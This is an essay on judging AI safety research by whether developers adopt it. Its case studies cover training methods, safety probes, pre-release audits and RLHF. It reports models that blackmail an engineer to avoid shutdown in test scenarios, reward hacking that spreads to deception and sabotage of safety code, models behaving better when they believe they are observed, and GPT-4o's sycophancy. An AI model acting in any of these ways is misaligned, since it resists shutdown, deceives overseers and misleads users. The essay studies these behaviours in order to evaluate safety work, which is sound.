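# Judging AI safety research by its use in deployed systems rather than by publication

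## Two ways to judge a piece of safety research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can do harm, through their own failures or through misuse, and how to prevent it. Its results mostly appear as papers, which other researchers judge by whether the claims are new and supported by the evidence. Research can also be judged by whether anyone who builds, tests or regulates AI systems uses the result. The same work can do well by one standard and badly or unclearly by the other.

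Inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models (the systems behind chatbots), is a good example. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a task, and the model tends to pick up bad habits from the examples along with the skill. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the bad habit in front of the training examples, then removed it for the test. The habit appeared much less often than in models trained on the unmodified examples. In a toy version, every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested without that line. This probably works because the instruction makes the habit unsurprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its general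 behavior during training.

As a paper, this did well. It was accepted at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews that year (ICLR, 2026). Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting* (a different paper with the same main title), tested the idea at the same time in four settings and found a similar effect. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven such experiments and argued on the forum LessWrong that people can misread the results. The technique itself creates a difference between training, where the instruction is present, and the test, where it is absent, so experiments have to control for that difference.

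An engineer deciding whether to train a company's next model this way would have different worries about the same work. Wichers and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on demonstrations, not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The technique also requires the developer to know the bad habit in advance, and in some cases it made models more willing to go along with harmful requests. An appendix to *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues, reports that a system prompt (the standing instruction that a business gives a model) such as "You are evil" brought the suppressed behaviour back fairly easily, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. This matters to any company with customers. A reviewer can accept these findings as honest reporting of limits, but they give the engineer reasons to test more before committing. We can't tell from the conference's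 decision what the engineer decided.

Results can also go into use without passing through a conference first. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published on the blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes remedies for a failure that researchers had found in models across the industry. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes took drastic actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. One remedy was to train Claude on conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved test results as much as roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. Anthropic, by its own account, has since updated Claude's safety training with methods from this work. That is good evidence of use, but the evidence that the methods help also comes from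 Anthropic, and it is based on test scenarios.

### Safety research, publication and deployment

The field has no agreed boundary, so ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, had to write its own definition before it could count papers. It defines safety research as work that aims to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". Its reasoning is that good results in development may not carry over to an application where the data are different or where someone feeds the system malicious inputs. The definition covers robustness, undesired bias, monitoring and the alignment of AI with human intentions. Other definitions include only the most serious risks, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. Under both kinds of definition, work counts as safety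 research because of its aim, whether or not it ever reaches a deployed system.

Publication covers several quite different things:

- Journals review at length, but they are slow, and their editors often do not know the safety literature.
- Conferences dominate in machine learning. They work to fixed deadlines and draw many of their reviewers from the people submitting papers.
- Workshops, often attached to conferences, filter less and usually do not count as formal publication.
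- Preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without review, and technical reports appear at once.
- Forum posts, on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, are just as fast. A few attract intense criticism and most get little expert attention.

Much of this comparison comes from *An alignment journal: features and policies*, in which the founders of a planned journal explain why they think the field needs one. They have a reason to find fault with existing venues, but the differences in speed and formal review are not in dispute. The reliability of reviewers is discussed later.

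Deployment means operating an AI system for real users or real tasks, inside or outside the company that built it. Research results are adopted rather than deployed, meaning that someone uses them to train, test, safeguard or regulate a system that is or will be deployed. Adoption can range from a trial to a fixed part of a company's process.

### From a finding to less harm

Five things have to happen before a result such as inoculation prompting protects anyone.

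1. There is a finding. Under the conditions of the experiment, the bad habit really does become rarer, and for the reason given.
2. The finding becomes a usable method. Other people can apply it to a large model with the data, staff and money they have, and without ruining the model for its ordinary work.
3. Somebody adopts it. A developer trains a model with it, say.
4. It operates effectively. The habit stays rare when millions of people use the model in ways that no experimenter thought of.
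5. There is less harm than there would have been. This can fail even if everything before it succeeds, for instance because the habit was never going to hurt anyone or because another safeguard would have caught it.

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a venue accepts it. They look at the finding, and they also learn something about usability if the authors release code or report what the method costs. They normally can't see what happens to the method after that, because review happens early and they don't work at the companies that might use it.

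Judging research by deployment starts with whether a developer has adopted the method. The developer may report this in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, safeguards and known risks at release, or in a post like Anthropic's. Adoption is indirect evidence that the method was usable, but much weaker evidence of how it performs in operation, which someone has to measure on the running system. Neither deployment nor publication directly shows a reduction in harm, which people can at best infer.

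Anthropic's account shows the gap between adoption and operation. Before it settled on the advice conversations, the company trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly on dilemmas that resembled the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 then scored close to zero for blackmail. Someone judging by use would have counted this as a success, but Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on other, held-out checks. They considered it risky because it made the remaining problem harder to detect.

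Not every useful result goes through all five steps in order. The discovery that models would resort to blackmail came without a remedy, but it served as a test that helped Anthropic find gaps in its training. A result is also useful if it leads a company to drop a safeguard that doesn't work, although outsiders then can't point to anything in the deployed system that came from it.

### Who can adopt a result

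Only frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can change how those models learn. So only they and developers of smaller models can use a training method like inoculation prompting.

Many more firms build products on those models through an API, which lets one company's software call another's model. These firms can adopt filters, monitoring tools and careful system prompts. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that the protections in a laboratory's own chatbot may be missing when a firm uses the model through an API, and that the firm then becomes responsible for safety. They found little or no published research on how many firms put such protections in place, or how well, so hardly anyone outside these firms knows what they have adopted.

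Evaluators, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. They use research mostly for its test designs. Standards bodies, such as the international organisations ISO and IEC, can write a method into a technical standard, and regulators can require the method or ask for proof that a company has done something equivalent. Standards bodies and regulators affect deployed systems indirectly. Including a method in a standard counts as adoption, but it changes a deployed system only if companies follow the standard.

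### Why the question is sharp in this field

Researchers in most applied fields face some version of this problem. A few features of AI safety make it worse.

Only a few companies hold the most capable systems. They also hold the logs of what users typed and what the model answered, the reports of safety incidents, the fine-tuning data, and the results of internal tests. Strauss and colleagues argue that this makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to check a company's safety claims. Academic partnerships exist, but they typically limit access tightly and require the company to approve publication. A university group can therefore show that a method works on a model it can download, but have no way to test or observe the method on the systems that most people use. If nobody adopts the method, the reason may be its quality, or only that the group has little contact with the people who decide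 whether to use it.

A good deal of safety research also never enters a reviewed venue. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, a large open database of research, to assemble their collection of papers. It contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to take the company's research from its website. Anyone who judged safety research by its publication record in such a database would have missed one of the most-cited groups in the field.

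The type of harm also affects how research can be judged. Much safety research concerns systems more capable than today's, and nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, such as the blackmail scenario. These are measurable tasks chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. Strauss and colleagues, however, stress harms that have already led to lawsuits, including claims that companion chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. For harms like these, one could in principle compare outcomes before and after a safeguard is introduced. They complain that companies have the data for such comparisons but little incentive to publish them.

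### Three counts of the literature

Three recent counts give partial answers to how much safety research there is and how close it comes to deployed systems. All three used language models to sort the papers, but their definitions of the field differ, so their totals do not give a single consistent estimate.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, written with Serena Oduro) started from 69,290 papers in the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models identified 2,182 safety papers from titles and abstracts. The number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Conferences on machine learning or language processing published 97.1% of the safety papers, but they also supplied about 97.5% of the whole collection, so safety papers were no more concentrated there than papers in general.

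The breakdown by type of evidence is more useful. Nearly 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. About 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system, together fewer than thirty papers. In AI ethics research, which the two authors counted separately, the shares for deployed systems and audits were each close to 5%.

The 0.8% figure describes where papers' evidence came from, not how often their methods were adopted. Every major chatbot may now use a method that its inventors tested only on benchmarks, and a careful study of a deployed system may have changed nothing. The count also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints, and the industry reports in which a company would describe the safeguards it uses. The models saw only abstracts, so they would have missed a deployment test described further into a paper.

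The definition of safety research also matters a great deal. Silva and Oduro chose a deliberately narrow one, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. They labelled as safety only 27% of the papers that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified as safety research, and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

Strauss and colleagues studied fewer institutions but used a broader category, safety and reliability, which includes problems such as bias and factual error in products already on sale. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The companies produced 383 of those papers and the universities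 795, but the companies' safety work had more influence as measured by citations.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-risk uses and behaviours, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. Searching titles and abstracts for keywords is imprecise, and the study excluded system cards. The results support the claim that little published research deals with these areas, but they don't measure how much work companies do on them privately.

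The remaining count comes from a public 2026 tracker of three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards. It lists 2,328 safety papers among 55,794. The share rises from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. The tracker's makers searched the full texts for affiliations and acknowledgements, and linked about 600 of the papers to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on their list. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder in 10.

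The count of these ties is a lower bound, since the tracker's makers estimate that they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, and the tracker misses preprints, reports and forum posts. Still, the share of safety papers with a link to an organisation or funder on the list has fairly clearly fallen, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the makers could retrieve. Most of the growth in papers has come from authors with no recorded connection to the organisations that specialise in safety or to the laboratories that could use their results.

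## What counts as adoption

Adoption is of little use as a standard if a citation by a company counts as much as a method the company uses to train every model. This section distinguishes six degrees of adoption because each needs different evidence.

| Degree | What has happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by a developer | The company refers to the result in its own paper, post or system card | The document itself |
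| Tried internally | Staff run the method on the company's own models or data | A report of the trial with its outcome, good or bad |
| Used in a pre-release test | The method helps produce a result that the company has in hand before release | A system card that describes the test and names the model |
| Used in training or as a live safeguard | The method shapes a released model, or operates while people use it | A statement naming the method, the model and the stage, ideally backed by training records or the settings of the running system |
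| Kept across model generations | The company uses the method again for later models | The same evidence for each later model |
| Confirmed by an outsider | Somebody with no stake in the claim has checked it | Access to the records or the system, and freedom to publish |

The order is rough, since a company can keep a test for years without changing how it trains its models. Confirmation also differs from the rest because it concerns the quality of the evidence. An outsider could confirm a small internal trial, while the only evidence for a safeguard that millions of people encounter may be the company's own statement.

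Anyone who claims adoption should be able to say which method is used, in which model, at what stage and since when. Terms such as "informed", "explored" and "builds on" need particular care because they can describe almost any degree of use.

The table is designed around developers. For a government institute that tests models, a published test protocol would replace the system card. For a firm that builds on someone else's model, the best evidence would be the configuration of its product.

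### The probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on probes is a good first case because the researchers also describe what the product required. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes an effort to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts people send to Gemini, Google's frontier language model.

For every token in a prompt, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers from inside the model, here from one of its middle layers, and turns them into a score for how likely the prompt is to be an attack. The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

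score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ denotes the activations at token j, and w is a set of weights the probe learns from labelled examples. If the score passes a threshold, the system can block the prompt or take other action.

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model because it uses activations the model computes anyway. Having another language model read every prompt instead can double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the one it guards. The DeepMind probes were over 10,000 times cheaper than a language model doing the same job.

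Averaging failed on long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several code repositories along with a question. DeepMind's team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmless and harmful requests placed among large amounts of code. An attack of 20 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only one part in 45,000 of the average, so the harmless code outweighs it.

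| How the classifier works | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe, average with learned weights ("attention") | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, counting only the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Probe, highest average within any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
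| Attention probe trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but it still spreads its weight over the whole prompt. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens overcorrects, probably because a million harmless tokens nearly always include a few that look suspicious. For further experiments, the team selected a design that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, averages the scores within it and takes the highest average. This makes a short attack stand out, usually without giving a high result for a single odd token.

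Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for the full set of long prompts don't fit in the chips' memory, so engineers have to keep moving data in and out.

The attention probe did very well on public datasets where the training and test prompts came from the same source. A study that tested it only on those datasets could reasonably have recommended it, but a company that then deployed it would have missed nearly nine in ten attacks hidden in long prompts.

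False alarms on ordinary traffic mattered far more to the team than missed attacks. The last column of the table is a weighted average of error rates, for which the team set three weights:

- 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, such as a routine coding question;
- 5 for a missed attack;
- 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate question about security, such as how a well-known breach happened.

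The reason is that attacks are very rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks. At its error rates on short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. A company that blocked every flagged prompt would annoy many customers for each attacker it stopped. Because of the weights, the attention probe, which misses most long attacks, also has a much lower weighted error than the version that catches all of them but flags 44% of long harmless prompts.

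A cascade reduces the errors further by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify prompts with intermediate probe scores. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to Flash otherwise. With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for Flash alone or the probe alone.

This works even though the probe is less accurate than Flash, probably because they make different mistakes. Flash raised false alarms on about 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as innocent stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

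According to one caption in the paper, the new probes outperform language models, but in the main results the selected probe has a higher weighted error (2.64%) than Flash alone (2.04%). Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap, so even the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain. They also acknowledge that they studied only what users type, not what the model answers, that their main experiments cover only cyberattacks, and that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

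Most of what another developer could learn from this paper came from the requirements of a real product. Million-token prompts, the heavy penalty for false alarms and the limit on cost per prompt all come from running a service. The choice of test data does too. The team took harmless training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another, with personal information removed. A university group could set similar requirements, but it would have to guess the numbers.

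Kramár and colleagues report that their findings "directly informed" Google's deployment of probes against cyberattacks, and they thank by name the engineers who added probes to Gemini. This is good evidence that Google deployed probes as a safeguard. It is weaker evidence that Google adopted any particular design, because a finding about long prompts could inform the deployment of a quite different probe.

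The same paper shows why a citation is weak evidence of adoption. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier proposed a probe that keeps a running average of the token scores and takes its peak. DeepMind's team cited and tested this design, which raised false alarms on 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. A count of citations by developers would still have recorded this one as a success. The Anthropic researchers had also studied cascades, so DeepMind's team was not rejecting all their work.

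### Inoculation prompting in Claude's training

Inoculation prompting, which asks a model to show a bad habit during training so that it doesn't pick the habit up, seems to have gone from paper to production very quickly. When Wichers and colleagues published *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025, the method didn't yet look ready for production. They had tested it mostly on small open models such as Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and its effect could depend heavily on the wording of the instruction. In one experiment, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced how much a model learned to agree with users who were wrong about a mathematics problem. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

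The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and to sabotage code for safety research. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehaviour worse, while telling the model that cheating was allowed greatly reduced it. Anthropic said that it already gave Claude this permission in training, as a backstop for cheating that it fails to detect.

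This experiment was an important step between publication and use. Wichers and colleagues had left reinforcement learning for future work, so Anthropic had reason to want evidence from its own kind of training. The experiment answered that open question. This case therefore includes two degrees of adoption, an internal trial and use in training.

The speed is less surprising given who did the research. Wichers and Ebtekar were in the Anthropic Fellows programme, which the company runs, and two of their co-authors, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, worked at Anthropic. The use may even have begun before the paper came out. The case shows how quickly a result can come into use when the researchers already have contact with the people who train the model, but it is little evidence of how likely this is for a group without such contact.

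Outside researchers have since repeated the claim of production use without confirming it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, cite Anthropic's own paper for it. To test the technique under conditions close to Anthropic's, they had to work out what those conditions probably were. They assumed that the company's training likely used answers the model had generated itself, with written reasoning included, and they built small fine-tuning experiments that each had one of these two features.

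They found that prompts resembling the inoculation instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even when the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Features borrowed from Anthropic's presumed set-up generally weakened the effect but did not remove it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity in a variant of the technique built around an invented word. Adoption alone doesn't show whether Claude carries any of this risk. The more immediate difficulty in verifying adoption is that the public claim was too vague for outsiders to reproduce what the company did.

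It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept the technique. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has headings for reward hacking tests and a training data review, but none for inoculation prompting. Its general description of the training mentions "a variety of techniques" and names reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among them. The missing heading is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the technique, since a method can be in constant use without getting one. The safest grade is use in training, as reported by Anthropic, with continued use in later models not established.

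### Steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A method can affect what a company knows about a model without changing the model, as activation steering did in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In activation steering, researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an idea. They then push the activations along or against that direction while the model runs, and compare the answers.

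Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 included 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence before an inspection. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% its answer mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic worried that the perfect score might therefore not carry over to real work.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the company looked into this:

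1. Researchers collected directions that might represent the idea of being in a test. Some came from pairs of sentences. They took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features that people can label, such as "fake or suspicious content".
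2. They pushed the activations against one direction at a time and ran the scenarios again.
3. As a control, they did the same with ten features chosen at random.

All the chosen directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0% to between 1% and 5%, with a high of 8–9%, while others left it at zero. The random features produced no misaligned actions, which makes it less likely that the researchers had simply damaged the model. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% measured in the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering.

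Steering raised the rate from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The researchers had tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the answers coherent, and they couldn't rule out that some directions mixed the idea of a test with ideas about ethics. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that its behaviour had also really improved.

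Anthropic used steering in a pre-release test to judge how far to trust a perfect score. This counts as adoption even though steering was not a safeguard in the released product. A definition that counted only training methods and live safeguards would miss this use, along with most of the value of research on how to test models.

The evidence of adoption is also better than for inoculation prompting. The system card gives the number of scenarios, the source of the directions, the control and the result, so another group with access to a model's activations could try to repeat the test. A report this detailed provides most of the evidence needed to show that a test took place. A company can describe a training method in as much detail, but outsiders may still have no way to check that the company used it.

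The method appears to have lasted. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 again has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the later card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Anthropic was therefore still studying the model's internals, but it could have done so without repeating the steering experiment.

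Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 independently, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. This supports Anthropic's reason for doing the experiment but does not verify the 8–9% figure. Checking that figure would require access to the model's activations.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The next case is a failure to adopt. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Researchers had documented it by 2023 (Sharma and colleagues, cited in Wichers and colleagues). Yet on 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic than the version it replaced. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first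 statement on the episode, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

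Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, began to withdraw it three days later, and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its written statement of how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but by its own account that research had not yet become part of the deployment process.

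If internal discussion or a written rule counted as adoption, OpenAI would have adopted research on sycophancy well before April 2025. But it had no specific test for sycophancy when it decided whether to release the model. The definition should therefore require that a result affects a step in building, testing or operating a system. Having an in-house research team doesn't meet that requirement, however good the team's work is.

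The account also shows that a company can run a test without giving it much influence over a launch. OpenAI explains that it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A sycophancy test used the same way might have produced a bad score and changed nothing. It therefore helps to ask what happens when a model fails a pre-release test. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. This promise is evidence of intention, and evidence of use would have to come from later system cards or release decisions.

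Companies can also differ in whether they adopt the same finding. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on sycophancy, and its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement on it. Asking only whether "the industry" has adopted research on sycophancy would miss differences between companies.

Outsiders learned what was missing from the release tests because OpenAI told them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticizes the company and compares its conduct with its public safety commitments, but it relies on OpenAI's own account of the missing tests. If OpenAI had withdrawn the update without explanation, users would still have known that the model flattered them, but they could not have known whether the company had ignored a sycophancy test or never had one.

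### Who can check a claim of adoption

Most claims of adoption, and most of the evidence for them, come from the developer. That doesn't make the claims false. Kramár and colleagues published results unflattering to their own probes, and OpenAI described its own mistake in some detail. But a company gains from appearing to use the latest safety research, and it chooses what to disclose.

System cards are the most useful public source for pre-release tests. They name the model, and the better ones describe the method in enough detail for others to criticise it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and it clearly labels the few that third parties ran. The UK AI Security Institute did some of that outside testing. System cards are less useful for training. Outside testers can describe how a finished model behaves, but they will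 usually struggle to tell which training method caused that behaviour.

The same card shows that a developer's statements about training can be wrong. Anthropic first reported that it had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, then corrected this to a mixture of the public training and test sets. The error did little harm, because the published scores came from separate puzzles outside the training data. But it concerned a simple fact about training, and Anthropic was much better placed to notice it than any reader.

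Live safeguards are a little easier to check from outside. A tester can send Gemini requests for help with a cyberattack and see whether something stops them, but can't easily tell whether a probe, a second language model or Gemini's own training was responsible. Somebody has to look at the running system to confirm that it uses probes.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, could do that. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. With enough access, the evaluators could read the training configuration for a new Claude model and see whether it contains inoculation prompts. They could also check whether a sycophancy test ran before a launch, what the result was, and who decided to proceed. If they stayed for several releases, they could establish whether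 a method survived from one model to the next, which is the degree of adoption that public documents cover worst.

An evaluator who sees only a prepared summary of the training has little more information than a reader of the system card. One who sees everything but needs the company's approval to publish can reassure the company's board but not the public. Because the pledges were voluntary, a company could also end the arrangement at an inconvenient moment.

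Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 could require outside checks. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own published safety policy can confirm the safeguards and tests that the policy names. A training technique that the policy doesn't mention could fall outside the audit, even if it matters more than anything in the policy. For research adoption, the most helpful audit would check specific claims, such as "this model was trained with inoculation prompting" or "a probe screens every prompt", against the company's records.

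Auditors and embedded evaluators could also verify adoption where full public disclosure would help attackers. If Google published the exact design and threshold of its probes, attackers could practise against a copy until their prompts got through. An outsider with access could confirm which products run the probes, and since when, without publishing the design or threshold.

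## Whether an adopted method lowers risk

Even if an auditor confirms that a company uses a safeguard in every product, people may be no safer. A method's safety effect is the change in expected harm when somebody uses it, where expected harm depends on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. This includes side effects. For example, a filter against cyberattacks, such as Gemini's probes, prevents some attacks but also blocks some people who are trying to fix a security flaw.

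A method's effect on risk also depends on what would happen without it, so equally effective safeguards could lower risk in one case and raise it in another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies would have released the models anyway, the safeguards probably lowered the risk. If they would otherwise have held the models back, the safeguards made the release possible and so added the risk of any harm they fail to prevent.

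### Why the effect is hard to measure

Some of the worst harms are rare. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in one conversation out of a million. A company that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. It would need about three million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. To show that a safeguard halves the rate, it would need tens of millions of conversations with the safeguard and as many without. A service with 500 million weekly users would produce at least 500 such failures a week. In July 2026, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued that even a year of testing reveals little about failures this rare, according to the group's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

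Researchers can build tests in which failures are more common, but then the tests differ from real use. In 68% of the safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covered by *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the model faces only single, isolated exchanges, whereas a real user may talk to it for hours or let it run software. A test can also make a dangerous model look harmless by allowing less thinking time than a determined attacker would pay for. Noam Brown of OpenAI told the Seoul workshop that GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor by only 82% to 79% on a cyber test, although the difference in use was large. The older model had thought for longer before answering.

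Models may also behave better when they expect to be watched, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported at the same workshop that models complied more often when they believed they were being observed, and that the difference grew with the stated chance of observation.

People change what they do once a safeguard exists. Developers train models to resist known attacks, and attackers then find new ones. Human overseers tend to trust an automated system more than they should. A company with a good monitor may give its AI agents access to more important systems, which increases the damage from any failure the monitor misses. A test that adds the safeguard to an otherwise unchanged system would not detect these changes.

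### RLHF from research to standard practice

It is hard to find a method from safety research that developers have adopted more widely than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), yet people still disagree about whether the research lowered risk. The method usually works like this:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer fine-tunes a language model on them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer.
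3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of two points means a chance of about 88%.
4. The developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model in step 1.

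Scoring outputs by human approval lets developers train for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, but what people approve of may not be true or good for them.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023), one of the researchers behind the method, says he first wrote about the topic in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An early prototype with language models didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, and a follow-up paper brought the method to a point where it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe eventually led its deployment.

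ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described RLHF as the principal way to fine-tune AI models. They consider it effective for teaching beneficial behaviour, but warn that optimising too much for approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was a public example of such sycophancy.

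### The dispute over RLHF's impact

Christiano never presented RLHF as a complete solution. In his account, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would study its failures and build on it. One possible successor is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He also thought researchers would learn more about risks from a real system than from arguments about one, and that they needed practice turning ideas into working systems.

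One objection was that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it hadn't been developed, developers would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. He accepted that most of the claimed benefits would disappear if training on human judgements could not work, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it couldn't.

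The longest argument was over the objection that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought the free chat interface mattered much more, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

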